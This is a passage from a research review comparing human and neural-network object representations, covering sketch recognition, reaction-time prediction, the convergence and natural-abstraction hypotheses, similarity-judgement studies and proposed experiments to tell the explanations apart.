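People and CLIP judged sketches from the same agents, but their raw scores are not comparable. CLIP chose among ten names, so guessing would be right 10% of the time, while people's class rate would be 19% from guessing. If *c* is the observed rate and *g* the rate from guessing, then (*c* − *g*)/(1 − *g*) estimates the share of sketches that the reader recognised:

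| Encoder | Added loss | People | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | None | −5% | −3% |
| VGG16 | Layer-by-layer | 45% | 16% |
| VGG16 | Distorted-sketch | 37% | 35% |
| CLIP | None | −4% | −1% |
| CLIP | Layer-by-layer | 55% | 96% |
| CLIP | Distorted-sketch | 79% | 96% |

People interpreted the VGG16 agents' sketches more accurately than CLIP did, although the difference nearly disappeared for the distorted-sketch loss. CLIP was much more accurate than people on the CLIP agents' sketches, as would be expected if those sketches contain features that CLIP responds to and people do not notice. CLIP's 96% is therefore a poor estimate of how recognisable those sketches are to people.

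People and CLIP also had different tasks. People could compare the sketch with the photographs directly, and might have matched a long horizontal shape to a photograph of a ship without recognising a ship in the sketch, while CLIP could compare the sketch only with names. A fair comparison would give both tasks to both people and CLIP. A shared code should also work in both directions, so a tester could ask people to draw the photographs with 20 straight lines and measure how often the receiver picks the right photograph.

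### Predicting how quickly people group

Adeli and colleagues provide the best evidence that a network's features can predict human behaviour towards objects. They tested people on the same dot pairs that they gave to the networks. Seventy-two students fixed their gaze on a dot at the centre of a screen. Another dot appeared, and one second later an everyday scene appeared behind both dots, with the dots flickering so that they stayed visible. The students pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether the dots lay on the same object or on different objects, as quickly as they could without making mistakes. The trial ended if an eye tracker detected that their gaze had moved by more than one degree.

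Each of the 255 scenes came in four versions, with the dots on the same object or different objects, and close together or far apart. This gave 1,020 trials. Each student saw only one version of a scene, so about 18 people contributed to the average reaction time for each trial.

The students were right 90% of the time. They answered faster when both dots were on the same object, and fastest when the dots were also close together. Distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. Answers took longer when the dots lay on parts with different textures, when they were near the object's edge, or when the scene contained several objects of the same category.

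The human results partly resemble Singal's finding that binding weakens with distance in vision transformers. People also found distant parts of one object harder to group, but distance mainly made them slower. Their accuracy on same-object pairs fell only from 92% for near dots to 90% for far ones, whereas Singal's probe became much less accurate on distant pairs.

To compare models with people, Adeli and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to predict the average reaction time from a model's features at the two dots. They trained it on nine tenths of the trials and tested it on the remaining tenth, changing the held-out tenth until they had a prediction for every trial. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual times, which is 1 if the two orderings of the trials match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

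Human reaction times are noisy, so no model could reach 1. Adeli and colleagues split the students into two random halves 20 times and found that the halves' average times correlated at 0.42. They call this the noise ceiling and divide each model's correlation by it:

| Model | Training | Correlation with people | Divided by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | Self-supervised | 0.348 | 0.83 |
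| DINOv2 transformer | Self-supervised | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional network | Copied from DINOv3 | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| MAE transformer | Self-supervised | 0.313 | 0.74 |
| First DINO transformer | Self-supervised | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| Transformer | ImageNet-21k labels | 0.247 | 0.59 |
| Transformer | ImageNet-1k labels | 0.249 | 0.59 |
| Convolutional network | ImageNet-21k labels | 0.235 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional network | ImageNet-1k labels | 0.197 | 0.47 |

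The score of 0.83 makes DINOv3 look closer to the maximum than it is, because the maximum is above 1. A score of 1 means only that the model predicts one half of the students as well as the other half does, and the other half is noisy. On the usual assumptions about noise, a model that predicted the true average exactly for every trial would correlate with half the students at √0.42 ≈ 0.65. DINOv3's correlation of 0.348 is about 54% of that.

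DINOv3 predicts more than the overall differences between near and far or same and different. Within each of the four versions, its predictions correlated with people's times at 0.32 to 0.43, compared with 0.20 to 0.33 for the worst model in the table. So even a network with weak object structure can predict part of what makes a trial hard. A useful baseline would use a few simple measurements, such as object size and each dot's distance from the nearest edge.

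### Object structure and the fit to people

To find out why some models fit people better than others, Adeli and colleagues also compared each model's fit with its affinity-map score, which measures how much more similar a central patch is to the rest of its object than to the surroundings. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.95. The correlation was still 0.92 when a linear formula replaced the two-layer network, so the result doesn't depend on a powerful readout.

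The comparison covers only nine models, and they are closely related. Four were trained with labels, and four of the other five belong to the DINO family. If both measures ranked the label-trained networks below the others but ordered the models at random within each group, the expected correlation would still be 0.75. The observed correlation is higher, but most of it could reflect the difference between these two groups, which differ in more than their object structure.

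Their retraining experiment is better evidence. When the label-trained transformers learned to match DINOv3's table of similarities between patches, their scores rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Matching DINOv3's summary of the whole image instead gave 0.59 and 0.58.

This doesn't yet show that grouping by object is the reason. DINOv3's table also contains similarities of texture, colour and position, and the retrained networks copied all of them. Matching the whole-image summary is a weak control, since it does little to constrain the patch features directly, and the readout uses those features. A better control would match DINOv3's features patch by patch, without matching the table. Another would alter the table before copying it, by removing the difference in similarity between same-object and different-object pairs at equal distances. If copying the altered table improved the fit to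 people as much as copying the original did, object structure could not be the explanation.

The comparison also depends on a readout fitted to human reaction times, so it tests whether the features contain information that predicts difficulty, not whether the network itself has difficulty with the same trials. Adeli and colleagues could run a stricter test with their same-or-different readout, which they trained without any human responses, by checking whether its confidence is lowest on the trials where people were slowest. Fitting to human data could not explain that agreement.

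### Why different learners might agree

Predicting behaviour is still compatible with very different representations. The main theoretical reason to expect more than that is an argument from convergence:

1. The world has structure that doesn't depend on who is looking. Beaks come with feathers, for example, and the parts of a cup move together.
2. A learner that predicts the world well, or acts well in it, has to use this structure.
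3. Among the many ways of using it, learning favours those that are simple and keep working when conditions change.
4. Different learners therefore arrive at similar representations, and people are one of those learners.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this for neural networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data or type of input. If the hypothesis is right, agreement between an encoder and people would suggest that both have found objects that are really there.

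The natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, extends the idea to any mind. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides it into three claims: many kinds of minds converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people use, and they mostly consist of information that stays relevant far away. For example, a water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation. Noise soon wipes out the details of how each particle moves, while the six numbers continue to matter for anything that interacts with the bottle. If the hypothesis is right, solid objects are an especially good candidate for a shared concept.

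Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. There are $2^{2^n}$ ways to sort all possible $n$-bit images into apples and non-apples. A child with no prior expectations would need about $2^n$ labelled examples to find the right way, but children usually need only one or two. They must therefore already favour certain ways of dividing up the world, and natural abstractions would explain which ones.

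The mathematical results behind the hypothesis concern which information survives over long distances, and Wentworth says they do not yet cover which minds will converge. He adds that a system could perform perfectly while scrambling everything on the way in and unscrambling it on the way out, so good performance alone doesn't guarantee shared concepts. For example, the drawing agents trained with the game loss alone played well with sketches that meant nothing to people. If the argument works, it depends mostly on the third step, which has the least support.

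A useful summary also depends on what a learner can observe and what it needs to do, so learners with different senses and tasks may keep different information even in the same world. For example, someone sorting balls by brand needs the pattern printed on them, which someone throwing a ball can ignore.

### Whether networks really converge

The evidence for convergence depends on the measure. A common one compares neighbours. For each image *i*, the tester finds the *k* images with the most similar features in network A, does the same in network B, and calculates the average overlap

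$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours and *n* is the number of images. With 1,000 images and *k* = 10, unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Other measures compare all the distances at once, so they also take into account whether dogs are closer to cats than to lorries.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that large networks can score higher on such measures for purely statistical reasons. After a correction based on shuffled data, agreement about neighbours still grew with network size, but most of the growth in overall agreement disappeared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) disputes part of this, showing that the correction itself can remove the growth in overall agreement when testers pick the best-matching layers, so overall convergence remains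 an open question. The paper also points out that the hypothesis claims networks share a representation, which is a much stronger claim than that they share neighbours.

This comparison needs an untrained baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, reports an overall similarity of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. A high score between two networks of the same design may therefore reflect the design more than anything the networks learned about the world.

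### Shared photographs, framing and labels

Even real agreement between networks and people could come from human influence on the networks rather than from the structure of the world. The networks mostly train on photographs that people framed around things they care about, and many also learn from labels or captions. Researchers also prefer to publish and study networks that are good at tasks people find useful.

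The type of image a network is trained on affects how well its features match activity in people's brains. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained the same DINOv3 design from scratch on 10 million images of one of three types: ordinary pictures (mostly from the web), satellite images, or microscope images of cells. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from a network's features, and tested it on other images. The best matches came from the largest models trained on the largest number of ordinary pictures.

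This result fits both explanations. A network trained only on images of cells has had no chance to learn about dogs, so a believer in convergence would also expect it to match people less well. The result does rule out the strong view that any sufficiently varied images lead to the same representation. For the largest model, the average correlation with brain activity was 0.09 after training and 0.03 before, so about a third of the final score required no learning.

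### Human judgements of similarity

Similarity judgements test shared representation more directly than reaction times do. In the usual task, people see pictures of three things and choose the odd one out. Someone who sees a dog, a wolf and a lorry will probably choose the lorry, which implies that they see the dog and the wolf as the most similar pair. With enough such choices, researchers can estimate how similar people find any two objects and compare the results with distances between a network's features. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), an early comparison of this type, found that a network's size and architecture had almost no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more.

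Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 kinds of objects. The ordinary comparison correlates human and model similarities across pairs of objects. The correlation was about 0.4 for networks trained on labels, about the same for SimCLR and similar self-supervised networks, and about 0.5 for CLIP. By this measure, labels seem to make little difference.

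The researchers then made the task harder by hiding which object was which. The procedure receives one table of human dissimilarities, *D*, and one from the network, *D'*, and has to match the objects using only the pattern of distances. It looks for the matching Γ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl},$$

where $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the degree to which human object *i* corresponds to network object *k*. If people and the network organise objects in the same way, the human "dog" should end up matched to the network's "dog".

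| Training | Right object, best models | Right broad category, best models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | about 20% | about 50% |
| Labels | about 10% | above 40% |
| Images only | chance | chance (about 15%) |

A random guess would pick the right object one time in 1,854. When Takahashi and colleagues took the best of 500 attempts for each network, SimCLR and a similar network reached about 25% for broad categories such as animals or tools, but MAE stayed at chance. The results were better when the networks' features were grouped into clusters. The SimCLR-type networks' clusters matched people's broad categories about as well as those of networks trained on labels. Training on images alone therefore seems to produce some of people's broad categories, but not their finer distinctions within them.

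Labels probably cause part of the difference. When SimCLR networks received further training on ImageNet's labels, two of the three went from chance to matching about 10% of objects. This is close to a controlled experiment, since the architecture and photographs stayed the same. People's choices may also depend on language, because someone who knows the words "dog" and "wolf" may use them when deciding what belongs together.

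A chance-level result does not prove that no fine structure is shared, because a small error in the distances can lead the matching procedure to a completely wrong solution. The study also left out the DINO family, which did best on the dot pairs. An obvious next step is to run DINOv2 and DINOv3 through the same procedure.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for the parts of a representation that many networks share. For each of 162 vision models, they measured how similarly the model represents each pair of 22,248 photographs of the same 1,854 kinds of objects, and split the resulting table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a score, which might be high for animals or for red things. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

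For a sample of these dimensions, people looked at the highest-scoring photographs and judged what they had in common. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by what they showed, and only 4% made no sense to people. Of the least shared, 78% made no sense. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with 42% accuracy compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

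This supports the convergence argument up to a point. The models differed in design, objective and training data, and Mahner and colleagues found no single one of these factors that explained the sharing. Untrained networks scored close to the minimum. But even the most widely shared dimension reached only 64% of the score expected from repeated analyses of the same model, and 42% is not far above guessing. The less shared dimensions also contributed as much to each model's similarities as the more shared ones. This may help explain why *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports that people's similarity judgements depend mostly on meaning and networks' mostly on appearance. The networks share some concepts with one another and with people, but these concepts leave out a large part of each representation.

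The study also does not remove the human influences. In a separate comparison of four networks that differed only in their training images, the network trained only on faces had the least widely shared dimensions. Among 23 networks with the same design and photographs but different tasks, those that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models are mostly suited to tasks people find useful, and that their photographs show everyday objects.

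### Tests that could separate the explanations

More correlations on ordinary photographs are unlikely to settle whether people share the features, because nearly every explanation predicts some agreement there. The most useful tests are those for which the explanations predict different results.

The tester can choose cases where models disagree. If two encoders give the same answer for 90% of dot pairs, their agreement with people on a random sample can differ by at most ten points, even if they work in completely different ways. If the tester shows people only the disputed pairs, exactly one encoder matches the human answer on each trial, so every trial helps to decide between them. Pairs of identical objects that touch are good candidates, since MAE and DINO did well on different kinds of pictures. The tester should find the disputed pairs automatically, without checking the human answers.

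Unfamiliar objects can separate the effect of language from the effect of the world's structure. A computer can generate solid shapes that have no name and show them from random viewpoints, so that neither captions nor photographers' choices could have taught an encoder the answers. People would judge which two of three shapes are most alike, and whether two dots lie on the same shape. If language explains why CLIP matches people better than SimCLR does, CLIP's advantage should shrink on these shapes. If encoders agree with people because both have learned the structure of the world, encoders trained only on images should match people about as well on these shapes as on familiar objects. Tan and colleagues' encoders, trained on film of a walk through a city, would be good candidates because their training involved no labels and little deliberate framing of objects.

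Errors are more informative than correct answers, since two systems can be right for different reasons. On the dot pairs, people were right 90% of the time and DINOv3 91.9%. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person and DINOv3 would still give the same answer on

$$0.90\times0.919+0.10\times0.081\approx 83.5\%$$

of trials. What matters is the agreement beyond this, which a standard measure called kappa expresses as

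$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-0.835}{1-0.835}.$$

The score is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the two always give the same answer. Their accuracies differ slightly here, so the maximum is a little below 1. DINOv3 was wrong on about 83 of the 1,020 trials, so the existing data would allow a first test. Adeli and colleagues used only correct answers in their main analysis. Some shared mistakes would mean little, because a blurred boundary is hard for anyone, so a simple edge detector should be given the same test. In the drawing game, the tester could compare which kinds people and CLIP confuse when they misread the same sketch.

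Interventions can test whether people and a network rely on the same evidence. A tester could repaint one door of a car, or cover the middle of a dog with a post, and measure how much each change slows people and how much it lowers the network's same-object score. If the two use similar cues, the changes that affect people most should also affect the network most. The tester could also remove the binding signal from the network, as Li and colleagues did, and check whether this harms the features' ability to predict people's reaction times more than removing an unrelated part of equal size does.

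For the sketches, the tester would delete one line at a time and record how this changes the photographs that people and the trained receiver choose. Suppose people stop recognising a ship when its hull is removed, while the receiver's choice depends on the exact angle of a line in the corner. Then people and the receiver are using different features, even if both pick the right photograph from the complete sketch.
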